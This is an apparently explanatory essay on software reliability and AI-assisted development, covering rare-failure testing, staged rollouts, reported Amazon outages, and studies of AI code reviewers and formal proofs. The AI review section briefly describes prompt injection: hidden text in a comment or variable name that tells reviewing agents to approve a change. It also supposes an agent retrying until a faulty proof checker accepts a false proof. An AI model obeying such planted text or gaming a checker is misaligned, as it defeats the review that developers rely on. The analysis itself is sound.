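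In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of each live request, and the shop discards its answers. This tests the new version on current traffic, including anything unusual about that day. The run needs roughly a second set of servers while it lasts, and the same protection against duplicate payments. It can also cause an outage if the new version shares the shop's database, because the new version starts with an empty cache and initially sends up to 10,000 requests a second to a database that can answer 1,000. The team should therefore copy only a small share of requests at first or give the new version its own database. Customers never see the shadow version's errors, so they don't reload the page in response, and the run may not reproduce the feedback that keeps a metastable failure going.

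Apart from the log script, a capacity model takes the least work, because it is only a calculation. The queue formula used earlier for code reviews, 1/(capacity − arrivals), also applies roughly to a database. If the database can handle 1,000 requests a second, a request spends an average of 2 ms there when 500 arrive each second, and 20 ms when 950 arrive. In this model, t(miss) rises with load, and the shop is in danger well before the hit rate falls to 90%.

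More detailed models can include timeouts and retries. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulators that step through events, and emulators that imitate running services. It uses a simple example to show how an engineer can refine such a model until it predicts when a service is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simpler model that predicts whether a system can get stuck in an overloaded state. Both are short workshop papers, so it isn't yet clear how well the methods work on a large company's systems. Any model also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of, such as another team's nightly import.

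For most caching changes, a log script and a rough capacity model are probably enough. They let the reviewer compare the hit rate the shop needs with the one it is likely to get. If the shop needs 90% and gets 95% now, but will fall to 80% once it adds currencies, she can ask for a larger database before anyone merges the change. Load tests and replays are worth the expense mainly when the two rates are close or an outage would be very expensive.

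The team should also have the program count its cache hits after release, though the early hit rate can be misleadingly low. In a staged rollout to 1% of customers with a separate cache, each product would get 0.2 requests a minute instead of 20, and the hit rate would be 17%. The team might then abandon a cache that would have reached 95% once all customers used it.

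## Failures that appear only after release

The shop can use yesterday's request log to work out how often customers would have hit its new cache. It cannot determine some other consequences of a change by measurement before release. A fault may be too rare to turn up in a test, customers may dislike something that works as intended, and code that works today may be hard to modify next year.

### How many tests would rule out a rare failure

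Suppose the agent's new checkout code charges the customer twice for one in every 100,000 orders. A test of 1,000 orders has about a 1% chance of including a double charge. If the shop takes 20,000 orders a day, it will double-charge a customer about once every five days.

To work out how much a test run without failures proves, let p be the chance that an order goes wrong. If orders are independent of one another, the chance that n orders in a row all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

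(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to the shop's 600,000 orders in 30 days.

| Test orders without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Double charges in 30 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1,800 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 18 |
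| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test alone isn't enough evidence to claim that. To claim fewer than one failure in a million, the shop needs about three million test orders without a failure. At 10 milliseconds each, they take a little over eight hours, which is easily manageable for the shop.

Software that can kill people has to meet much stricter limits. If a flight-control program must fail less than once in a billion hours, the same rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 machines. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of such software because they require far too much testing. They also found that models of how reliability grows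 as testers remove bugs don't avoid the problem.

Running several separately written programs side by side does not solve this problem either. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But a team would have to observe the pair for an impossibly long time to confirm that the failures are independent. Agents make it easy to write a second version, but two versions from the same model may well share a mistake.

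In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. An online shop is in a better position than an aircraft maker because it can refund an occasional double charge.

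The bound also applies only to the version that the team tested or ran. At 20,000 real orders a day, the shop needs 150 days to process three million. If the team changes the checkout every week, each version handles only 140,000 orders, and a week without failures supports a bound of about 1 in 47,000. When agents speed up merging, each version handles fewer orders before it is replaced. The team may reasonably argue that last week's change to the gift-card page can't cause double charges, so earlier orders still count, but that argument depends on someone understanding the code.

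### Why test orders differ from real orders

The 3/n rule assumes that the test orders resemble future orders in every way that affects the failure, and that orders fail independently. Real traffic often violates both assumptions.

The discount-code flaw appears only on the last evening before a code expires. If the team runs three million test orders dated mid-June, all of them succeed, and the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in a million. But on 30 June, every Californian who enters the code after 5 p.m. gets an error. When a fault depends on the date, all the orders from one day count as a single trial. Thirty days without a failure therefore support only the claim that failures occur on fewer than about 10% of days.

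A supplier's record of millions of trouble-free hours at other companies has a similar weakness, since those companies may never have used the function the shop needs. Attackers also break the assumption that test traffic resembles real traffic. Random testing might hit a dangerous input once in a billion attempts, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time.

Other failures depend on timing. In October 2025, a fault in DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon's cloud business AWS, disrupted services across AWS. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, attributes it to a race condition in the software that automatically manages DNS, the system that translates names into internet addresses. A race condition is a fault that appears only when separate processes act in the wrong order. Here it erased the entry that programs used to reach DynamoDB in one region. A test can run millions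 of times without producing the order that causes the failure. Hall also notes that the published cause was a defect in the automation, not AI-written code, and that blaming AI for every outage hides the mechanisms that make outages possible.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's online store had several outages in early March 2026, and news reports linked them to AI coding tools. During one, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Fortune) that more than 22,000 users complained to the tracking site Downdetector, and that Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment". The outage lasted about six hours, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Fortune).

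Amazon agrees that its retail technology staff reviewed several outages at a weekly meeting, and that one of them involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The table shows what remains in dispute. Its middle column gives Fortune's account of claims that the Financial Times and CNBC drew from internal documents and emails.

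| Question | Press reports | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did the outages have a common cause? | A draft briefing named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter | They were separate and unrelated |
| What part did AI play? | The draft linked AI-assisted changes to several incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
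| Did approval become stricter? | Senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | Amazon introduced no such requirement |

Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* presents the rule requiring a senior engineer's approval as fact, but it retells the Financial Times report, so it doesn't independently confirm the rule. According to Amazon, the Financial Times later corrected some of its claims. CNBC quoted a memo in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, but Amazon could have added friction without requiring that approval.

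Part of the dispute is about wording. A change that an engineer writes herself on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted, even though no AI wrote the code. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a sceptical commentary from Last Week in AWS, mocks Amazon for relying on this distinction. Amazon also calls the cause of the incident "unrelated to AI". That is hard to accept when an AI tool supplied the bad advice, although an engineer who read the same wiki page might have made the same mistake.

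Amazon doesn't say which outage followed from the advice. Fortune's headline links the advice to the website crashing, but the public record doesn't establish that AI played any part in the six-hour outage. The incidents therefore aren't good evidence that AI-written code fails more often, but they do show how a failure can start outside the code that a reviewer reads. A colleague who sees only the engineer's change has no reason to suspect the wiki, and she'll probably approve the change if she checks it against the same page.

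An earlier case provides better evidence for stricter approval. In December 2025, the AWS service Cost Explorer went down after engineers let Amazon's AI tool Kiro make changes. Techzine reports that the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual change. A senior employee told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Stack, that the engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that there was a second outage at AWS, but confirms that it now requires peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack notes that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer.

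A second review at $50 pays for itself if it prevents one $10 million outage in 200,000 changes. If a failure could do at most $500 of damage, the review would have to prevent one in every ten changes. Extra checks on checkout and pricing therefore make more sense than the same rule for every AI-assisted change, which would also not cover a dangerous change that an engineer wrote without AI.

Broader figures on incidents are weak. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. AI-generated code introduced almost twice as many critical problems in operation as human-written code that a colleague had reviewed. But most teams said they often release AI-generated code without checking it line by line, so the difference could come from the missing review as much as from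 who wrote the code. The article gives no sample size or method, and New Relic benefits if readers conclude that they need more monitoring. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the revert rate did not rise, although that measure could have missed many failures.

### When the code works and the customers leave

A release can also fail when the software has no faults. Suppose 3% of the shop's visitors buy something, and an agent redesigns the product page as the product manager asked. If only 2.9% buy after the redesign, the shop loses about 670 of its 20,000 orders a day. No test can find this loss, because the page works as requested.

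The shop can look for it by showing the old page to half its visitors and the new page to the other half, chosen at random. A common rule of thumb gives the number of visitors it needs in each group:

visitors per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share of visitors who buy and d is the smallest difference the shop wants to detect. This number gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With p = 3% and d = 0.1 percentage points, the shop needs about 466,000 visitors in each group. A shop with 20,000 orders a day would reach that number in a day and a half, though it should run the experiment for at least a week because weekend customers may behave differently. A shop with 200 orders a day would need about 140 days, and by then an agent could have redesigned the page several more times.

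An agent can produce ten designs for an online shop in an afternoon, but the number of visitors limits how many the shop can test. The shop can run several experiments at once if the changes don't affect one another. It also has to choose what to measure, because a design that hides the delivery charge until the last step may raise sales this week but lead to more returns next month, and some customers may never come back.

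### Releasing a change in stages

Since tests can't rule out these problems, a team can limit how many customers they reach. One common method uses a feature switch, a setting that the program reads while it runs. For the new checkout, the rule might be:

*If the new checkout is on for this customer, run the new code. Otherwise, run the old code.*

A staged rollout with such a switch might go as follows:

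1. The team releases the new code with the switch off. The servers now hold both versions, but every customer still gets the old one.
2. The team turns the new checkout on for employees, who place real orders.
3. It turns the new checkout on for 1% of customers. A fixed calculation on the customer number selects them, so nobody moves back and forth between versions.
4. It compares errors, speed and sales with those of similar customers who use the old version during the same hours.
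5. If a measurement crosses a limit that the team set beforehand, an engineer or an automatic rule turns the switch off. Otherwise, the team widens the release to 10%, then half, then everyone.
6. After a few weeks without trouble, the team deletes the switch and the old code.

If the faulty change has a switch, turning it off can take seconds. Without one, the team can roll back the release by putting the previous version of the program back on the servers, but a rollback usually takes longer and also removes every other change in the same release. A revert removes only the faulty change, but the team then has to build, test and release the program again.

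Switches make testing harder if they pile up. Ten independent switches allow 1,024 combinations, and the team will probably test only a few of them. Step 6 is easy to neglect because nothing breaks when the old code stays.

The 3/n rule also shows how much a small first stage can miss. The table gives the time the shop needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Customers on the new version | Orders a day | Fault in 1 of 1,000 orders | Fault in 1 of 100,000 orders |
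|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 15 days | about 4 years |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1.5 days | 150 days |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 3.6 hours | 15 days |

Small stages are most useful for common faults. If the new checkout rejects a tenth of all orders and the team takes an hour to react, a full release loses about 83 orders, while a 1% release loses about one. With a rare fault, the new version has to process the same number of orders, on average, before the first failure, however quickly the shop widens the release. A small stage then delays the discovery without sparing many customers. A day at 1% without failures is little evidence against a fault that affects one in 100,000 orders. Some faults appear only under full traffic, such as a database overload when everyone's requests miss the cache.

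### What a rollback cannot undo

Turning off a feature switch restores the program's old behaviour but doesn't undo the harm already done. If the new checkout shows customers one another's addresses, turning it off stops further leaks, but customers may still remember the addresses or have screenshots of them. Even a 1% release could expose 200 orders in a day.

Corrupted records are hard to repair, and rolling back the code doesn't fix them. Suppose a shop's new code rounds a gift card's balance down to whole dollars each time a customer uses the card, and nobody complains for three days. After a rollback, a card with a balance of $17 may have held $17.05 or $17.95, and the stored balance doesn't show which. Restoring a backup from before the release would recover the missing cents but erase three days of orders. The shop has to recalculate each balance from its payment records, if it kept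 them, and some customers have already spent the wrong amount.

A rollback can cause a failure if the new version has saved data in a form that the old version can't read. The team can reduce this risk by splitting the change into steps. The new code first writes balances to a new field while keeping the old field up to date. The team compares the two fields for a few weeks, then makes the program read the new one, and later deletes the old one. This takes more releases and more review, but the team can roll back at any point before it deletes the old field.

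A rollback also comes too late for harm that is slow to appear. A security hole may do no damage until someone finds it a year later. Customers who dislike a new checkout page may gradually leave after the experiment testing it ends. By then, a hundred later changes may depend on the code, and removing it would take substantial work.

A team short of reviewers could therefore review a change to a page's layout lightly, as long as the change is behind a switch and stores no data. It should spend the time it saves on changes that alter records, delete data or handle personal information. An agent can suggest which changes are reversible, but a reviewer should check its answer, because even a small edit to a page can send addresses to an advertising company, and switching the edit off won't retrieve them.

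### What the code costs later

Code that is hard to understand can also cause harm gradually, because every later change takes longer. Two studies of AI-assisted programming seem to disagree about how often this happens.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, 39 with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 new developers a solution from one of these groups to extend without AI.

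| Result of the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean CodeHealth score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI assistance had made the code harder to extend. In the first phase, the median developer with an AI assistant had finished about 31% sooner than the median developer without one, but that comparison is weaker because the researchers let people who preferred AI use it instead of assigning it at random.

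The study did not find a penalty for AI-assisted code, but it does not rule one out. The researchers had aimed for 128 developers in the second phase and got 75, enough to detect a large effect reliably but not a small or medium one. Their 95% interval for the difference in median times runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, which would be a penalty of about 22%. The results also cover only the third of assigned developers who submitted a working solution. If difficult code made some of the others give up, the measured times would not include that effect.

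Borg works at CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth measure, but completion time doesn't depend on that measure. The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly with tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and no participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examines what happened in open-source projects after they adopted Cursor. It uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, like the study of the company with the doubling target, but compares whole projects instead of individual developers. According to a summary by Borg and colleagues, it covers 806 GitHub projects. Commits and added lines rose sharply after adoption, but so did code complexity and the number of warnings from static analysis, which looks for likely problems without running the program. The early gain in speed tended to fade as the maintenance burden grew.

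Both results can be right because a project can become harder to maintain even if each piece of code is as good as before. Suppose a project has 100 functions and 10 warnings, and Cursor helps its developers add 50 more functions of the same quality. The project now has 15 warnings, and anyone who replaces a shared library has 50% more code to go through. A developer who extends a single function, as in the experiment, would notice no difference.

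CodeHealth measures quality as an average across files, so a large volume of code doesn't in itself lower the score. In the first phase of *Echoes of AI*, one submission made with AI added 10,788 lines to a system of about 2,500 and still had the second-highest CodeHealth score. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. The median solution written with AI was slightly shorter than the median one written without it, but a few such additions can account for most of a project's growth.

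Small slowdowns also compound. If each change makes the next one 1% slower, an experiment with one handover and 75 developers would almost certainly miss the effect. After 50 changes, the next one would take about 64% longer than the first.

The Cursor study's comparison assumes that the projects that adopted Cursor would otherwise have developed like the other projects. But developers may try a new tool just as they start a period of intense work. Their output would then rise for a while and leave a larger, more complex codebase behind, even if Cursor had no effect. The second phase of *Echoes of AI* avoids this problem because it assigned code to developers at random.

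Neither study shows whether AI saves money over the life of the code. Suppose an assistant cuts the time for a four-hour feature by 31%, saving about 1.2 hours, and developers later make ten changes to that feature at two hours each. If those changes take 6% longer because the code was AI-assisted, the initial saving is lost. The experiment's results are consistent with a slowdown more than three times as large, but also with code that is considerably quicker to change.

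## AI reviewers and formal proofs as substitutes for human review

In the June 2026 paper *The End of Code Review*, computer scientist Monperrus argues that a team that can't review every change should stop having people review most of them, because agents can now do the reviewer's job.

Monperrus says code review serves to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge and keep colleagues aware of how the code is changing. He argues that an agent can do each of these more cheaply. It can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function a change touches, while a person mostly reads the changed lines. It can work at any hour, and besides describing a problem, it can fix it and run the tests.

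Monperrus also considers human review of agent-written code a dead end. People approve the code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval gives little assurance that it is correct, and the queue of changes awaiting review grows as agents get faster. As reviewing agents improve, they leave fewer defects for a person to find, but the person's time costs as much as before. He thinks human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth.

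Monperrus's paper has no data of its own, and some of the evidence it cites is weak. Its main evidence that agents can review code is that they solve most SWE-bench tasks, which shows that they can write patches that pass tests. Finding faults in someone else's patch is a different task, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed. To show that human reviewers miss deep bugs, Monperrus cites the Microsoft talk by Czerwonka and colleagues, which reported how many review comments concerned defects, not how many defects reviewers caught. His point about queues has better support, since the company that He and colleagues studied kept pace only by letting more changes skip human review.

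Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that a named person must be accountable for. The practical disagreement is therefore about which changes need human approval.

### Faster decisions in projects with AI reviewers

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether AI review is faster. It covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 public projects that all went through the same stages. At first, only people and simple bots reviewed changes. The projects then added language models that comment on the changed code, and later agents that can also look up other files and run tools.

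The table shows the time from opening a pull request to the final decision, in days per thousand changed lines.

| How the projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Before AI reviewers | Change once agents reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Few language-model reviewers, then agents quickly | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |
| Language-model reviewers on almost everything, then agents | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |

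The last group had less to gain because, even after agents came into use, its members who worked without AI settled 61% of their pull requests in a two-turn exchange.

Dividing the time to a decision by the size of the change may exaggerate the gains. A 50-line change that takes a day scores 20 days per thousand lines. If an AI tool writes the same change in 100 lines and the decision still takes a day, the score drops to 10. The share of changes above 500 lines stayed about the same in these projects, but smaller changes may have grown, as they did at the company with the doubling target. All 207 projects adopted AI reviewers, so the data also lacks a comparison group.

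Some of the time saved probably comes from people reading less. When an agent opened the review or several agents took part, agents did the inspection in 75 to 95% of the pull requests and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

We don't know whether more defects got through. Zhong and colleagues judged quality by six warning signs in the review process, such as a decision that takes more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines or a missing description. At least one sign appeared in 69 to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed and in 78 to 94% of those that AI helped to review. Most of the difference comes from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that uses one AI reviewer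 for every pull request meets that definition automatically. Relying on one reviewer is a risk if it always misses the same things, but the sign doesn't measure how many defects get through.

In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 78% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. This is weak evidence about defects, because people can't easily see what they have missed. The survey also did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume.

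There are also signs that people now read code less closely. In the public repositories covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell both for AI-written changes and for changes with no detected AI use. As at the company with the doubling target, the cause could be that people paid less attention or that AI reviewers raised the obvious points first.

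### How often AI suggestions are right

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code from 300 public projects, up to November 2025. Many of the comments suggested replacement code that the code's author could accept directly.

| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions made | 88,011 | 25,673 |
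| Share adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Adopted suggestions (calculated) | about 14,600 | about 14,500 |
| Unadopted suggestions for each adopted one (calculated) | 5.0 | 0.8 |

Code authors accepted about as many improvements from agents as from people, but agents also made far more unwanted suggestions. If an author needs two minutes to dismiss each unwanted suggestion, the five that accompany each useful AI suggestion take ten minutes, which costs $12.50 at $75 an hour.

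An unadopted suggestion isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that someone had replied to. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, for instance because it would have broken the build. In another 24.0%, the agent had found a real problem but the developer fixed it differently. A further 16.4% of the suggestions were unnecessary, and in 10.2% of cases the developer preferred another style or design.

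If the 28.7% applied to all unadopted suggestions, about 24% of the agents' suggestions would have been wrong. This figure is rough because about 86% of the conversations that agents started got no reply. People may reply mainly when they disagree, or they may ignore the worst suggestions.

The gap in adoption rates probably exaggerates the difference in accuracy. A colleague can withhold approval until the author makes the change, while an author can usually ignore a bot. A colleague also has to type each suggestion, so she may make only those she thinks are worth the effort. Agents have also improved since November 2025, so these rates may already be out of date.

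The comments are also relevant to Monperrus's claim that agents can serve every purpose of review. More than 95% of the agents' comments proposed an improvement or pointed to a possible defect. Human reviewers made such comments too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agent-written code were questions about what the change was for or why the author had made it. In another 4 to 6%, they shared knowledge, such as where the project already had an example to follow. An agent could be told to ask such questions, but the ones in this study rarely did. In the discount-code example, the most useful comment would have been a question about which time zone "midnight" referred to.

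### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review and benefits if companies buy a separate reviewer. In public projects, Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code.

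Suppose the shop's agent takes "the last day" to mean a UTC day. A second copy of the same agent, given the same request and the new code, will probably read "day" the same way, find that the code matches, and approve it. The second copy may still catch a misspelt name or a forgotten case, because the first copy made those mistakes by accident.

Suppose an agent's changes contain 100 defects and one reviewing agent misses 20 of them. If a second reviewing agent also misses 20% of defects, and its misses are independent of the first's, it catches 16 of the remaining 20 and leaves four.

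Now suppose that 15 of the 100 defects come from misunderstandings that every copy of the model shares. Each reviewer misses all 15, plus five of the other 85 by accident. One reviewer still misses 20 defects, so a test of a single reviewer would show no difference. But a second reviewer can catch at most five of those 20, the ones the first missed by accident.

| Reviewing agents | Defects left if misses are unrelated | Defects left if 15 are shared |
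|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 15.0 |

For two reviewers who each miss a share q of the defects, the general formula is

share that both miss = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same defects. With q = 20%, the shared misses in the table correspond to a ρ of about 0.7. A team can estimate ρ by planting 100 known defects and counting how many both reviewers miss.

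A less accurate reviewer with different weaknesses can be more useful than a second copy of a good one. A person who misses 40% of defects, for reasons unrelated to the agent's, would reduce the 20 defects left by the first agent to eight, while a second agent of the same kind would leave 15.3. The real gain may be smaller, because the same vague request can mislead both the person and the agent, and the person may read less carefully after seeing that an agent approved the change.

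She also has to look at the code itself. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying the flags removes false alarms, but a person who checks only the flags won't see the 20 defects the tool missed.

Monperrus recognises that models of one family may share blind spots. He proposes running several agents, built on different models and instructions, and merging a change only if they all agree. This would help to the extent that their mistakes differ, but it would also increase false alarms. If three independent reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound changes, 27% of sound changes will be blocked.

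Giving the reviewer different information may help as much as using a different model. An agent that can read the shop's emails to customers might notice that the shop promised them "until midnight", even if that agent is no cleverer than the one that wrote the code.

A malicious contributor can also cause reviewing agents to fail together by hiding text in a comment or variable name that instructs them to approve the change. Text that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on other copies. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against such attacks.

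### What machine review costs

The tokens for an AI review are cheap. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had four agents review each of their 465 pull requests for security, speed, design and logic, and a fifth agent repair what they found. The review used about 85% of the tokens. A typical change to hard-to-maintain files took 22 to 35% more tokens than a change of the same size to well-kept files, or about 91,000 to 360,000 more, depending on the model. This implies a total of very roughly 0.4 to 1 million tokens for a change to the harder files.

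At a hypothetical average price of $2 per million tokens, running the agents once would cost between $0.80 and $2, compared with about $49 for 39 minutes of a reviewer's time. A team could run the agents many times for less than the cost of one human review.

The cost per comment was also 30 to 42% lower for a typical change to well-kept files than for one to hard-to-maintain files. The researchers did not check whether the comments were correct, and one of them, Borg, works for CodeScene.

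The larger expense is deciding what to do about the comments. Maintainers had already merged all 465 pull requests, but the agents commented on 81 to 94% of them, depending on the model. Some of these comments may concern real faults that the maintainers missed, but blocking every change that receives a comment would hold up most of the work that projects accept. If an engineer spends ten minutes sorting the comments on a change, that costs $12.50, at least six times as much as the tokens.

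Machine review is also less repeatable than Monperrus suggests when he calls it deterministic. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues used the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness and ran 27 of the pull requests three times with each model. Two models used about the same number of tokens each time. For the third, the variation in token use between runs was nearly half as large as the variation between pull requests. Token counts don't show whether the review comments changed, but an agent that takes a different path through the code may well make different comments. The researchers' safeguards also had to stop 120 of the third model's review sessions because it got stuck or ran too long. An automatic process should treat such a session as a missing review, since the absence of comments could otherwise be mistaken for approval.

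### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A formal proof can check code without relying on a second model's judgement. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the program always does it. A proof checker, which is an ordinary program, verifies every step. Lean is one system in which people can write both the program and the proof.

The shop's promise of 10% off orders from $100 could have this specification:

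*For every order of $100 or more, the price is 90% of the order. For every smaller order, the price is the full amount.*

Suppose the code again gives the discount only if the order is more than $100. Two earlier tests, with orders of $50 and $150, missed this fault. A proof that the code meets the specification has to cover every order, including one of exactly $100. The code charges $100 for that order, but the specification requires $90, so no valid proof exists.

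Once the developer changes the rule to "at least $100", the proof needs only two cases. The code charges 90% if the order is $100 or more, and the full amount if it is less. These cases cover every possible order, so this rule needs no further tests, provided the specification is right.

The specification can be wrong in the same way as a test. If the agent mistakenly writes "more than $100" into both the code and the specification, the proof still succeeds, because the checker has no access to what the shop promised. A person therefore has to read the specification, though in this example that means reading two sentences instead of the code.

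A specification can also be correct but leave out something important. An obvious requirement for a file compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that returns every file unchanged meets this requirement but saves no space. Similarly, a proof could establish that no price from the shop's cache is ever more than 60 seconds old, but the hit rate would still depend on the customers.

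Agents make long proofs much more practical. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs that parts of a widely used C compression library never read or write outside the memory they are supposed to use. The proof work also exposed a defect in the library. It contains about 1.04 million lines, three quarters of which are automatically generated statements of what remained to be proved. The proofs for two functions each took about 38 lines per program statement, although one function is more than twenty times the size of the other.

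If the checker accepts the million lines of proof, reviewers need to judge only the specifications and the simplified models of the code, which come to about 9,000 lines. At the rough rate of 37 lines an hour used for Bun, that would take about 240 hours and cost about $18,000. The true figure could be quite different, but this much review is clearly too expensive for a small change to an online shop.

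Memory safety is well suited to formal proof because it means the same thing in every program and doesn't depend on what customers want. Proofs also work well where mathematics defines the right answer. AWS uses a proved program called SampCert to add random noise to statistics so that they don't reveal facts about individuals. Tests check this noise poorly because a slight error in its distribution can expose people's data while the output still looks random. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), SampCert's proof takes more than 12,000 lines, and the program is more than twice as fast as a common alternative on one of its main tasks.

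### The faults outside lean-zip's proof

Lean-zip shows what can go wrong even when a proof holds. It is a version of zlib, a very common compression library, written in Lean. AI agents proved it correct, according to Infosec Decoded's *Formally Verified Code* (2026).

In April 2026 a programmer tested lean-zip with a fuzzer. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, reports a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory, which can crash the program and sometimes lets an attacker take control of it. Infosec Decoded reports two bugs in total across 105 million runs, both outside the proved code.

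The other bug allowed an input to exhaust the computer's memory. In a discussion of the post *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, opened by bumbledraven (2026), a reader quotes the programmer's explanation that the specification was missing there. Nobody had stated what the program should do in that situation, so there was nothing to prove. The reader objects that the post's title suggests the proof failed, although the fuzzer found no error in the proved code. That objection is fair, but someone who runs lean-zip on a public server needs protection from faults in both the proved and the unproved code.

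Fuzzing found no failures in the proved part in 105 million runs. If that were the only evidence, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about one in 35 million for inputs like those tested. The proof, by contrast, covers every input, including those an attacker would choose. Regehr (2026) described a very similar experience from about 15 years earlier, when he fuzzed CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness.

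The checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 accepting a tiny "proof" of a theorem that took mathematicians centuries to prove. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Earlier Lean proofs aren't necessarily wrong, but an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof might stumble on such a bug, and nobody would notice if nobody reads the proof. Running important proofs through a second, separately written checker is a sensible precaution.

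A team that relies on a proof still has to ask who approved the specification, which parts of the running program the proof covers, and what it assumes about the rest. Fuzzing is a low-effort way to test those assumptions.

### Assigning human review by possible damage

Even people who want much less human review would keep it for dangerous changes. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should review changes to payments, permissions, database structure and interfaces that other teams share, no matter who wrote them. CodeRabbit releases most low-risk changes without human review. Gill's company sells an alternative, but his list is close to the one Monperrus gives, and the arithmetic supports reserving human review for dangerous changes.

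The value of adding a person after an AI reviewer is

value of human review = d × q × k × L

Here d is the share of changes with a defect, q is the share of defects that the AI reviewer misses, k is the share of those that the person catches, and L is the loss from a defect that gets through. Suppose d is 1%. With the earlier values of 20% for q and 60% for k, the person catches a defect in 0.12% of changes, or 12 in 10,000. The losses below are invented.

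| Change | Loss from a missed defect | Value of human review |
|---|---|---|
| Wording on a help page | $200 | $0.24 |
| Layout of a product page, behind a switch | $5,000 | $6 |
| Discount rules at checkout | $50,000 | $60 |
| Conversion of all customer records | $2,000,000 | $2,400 |

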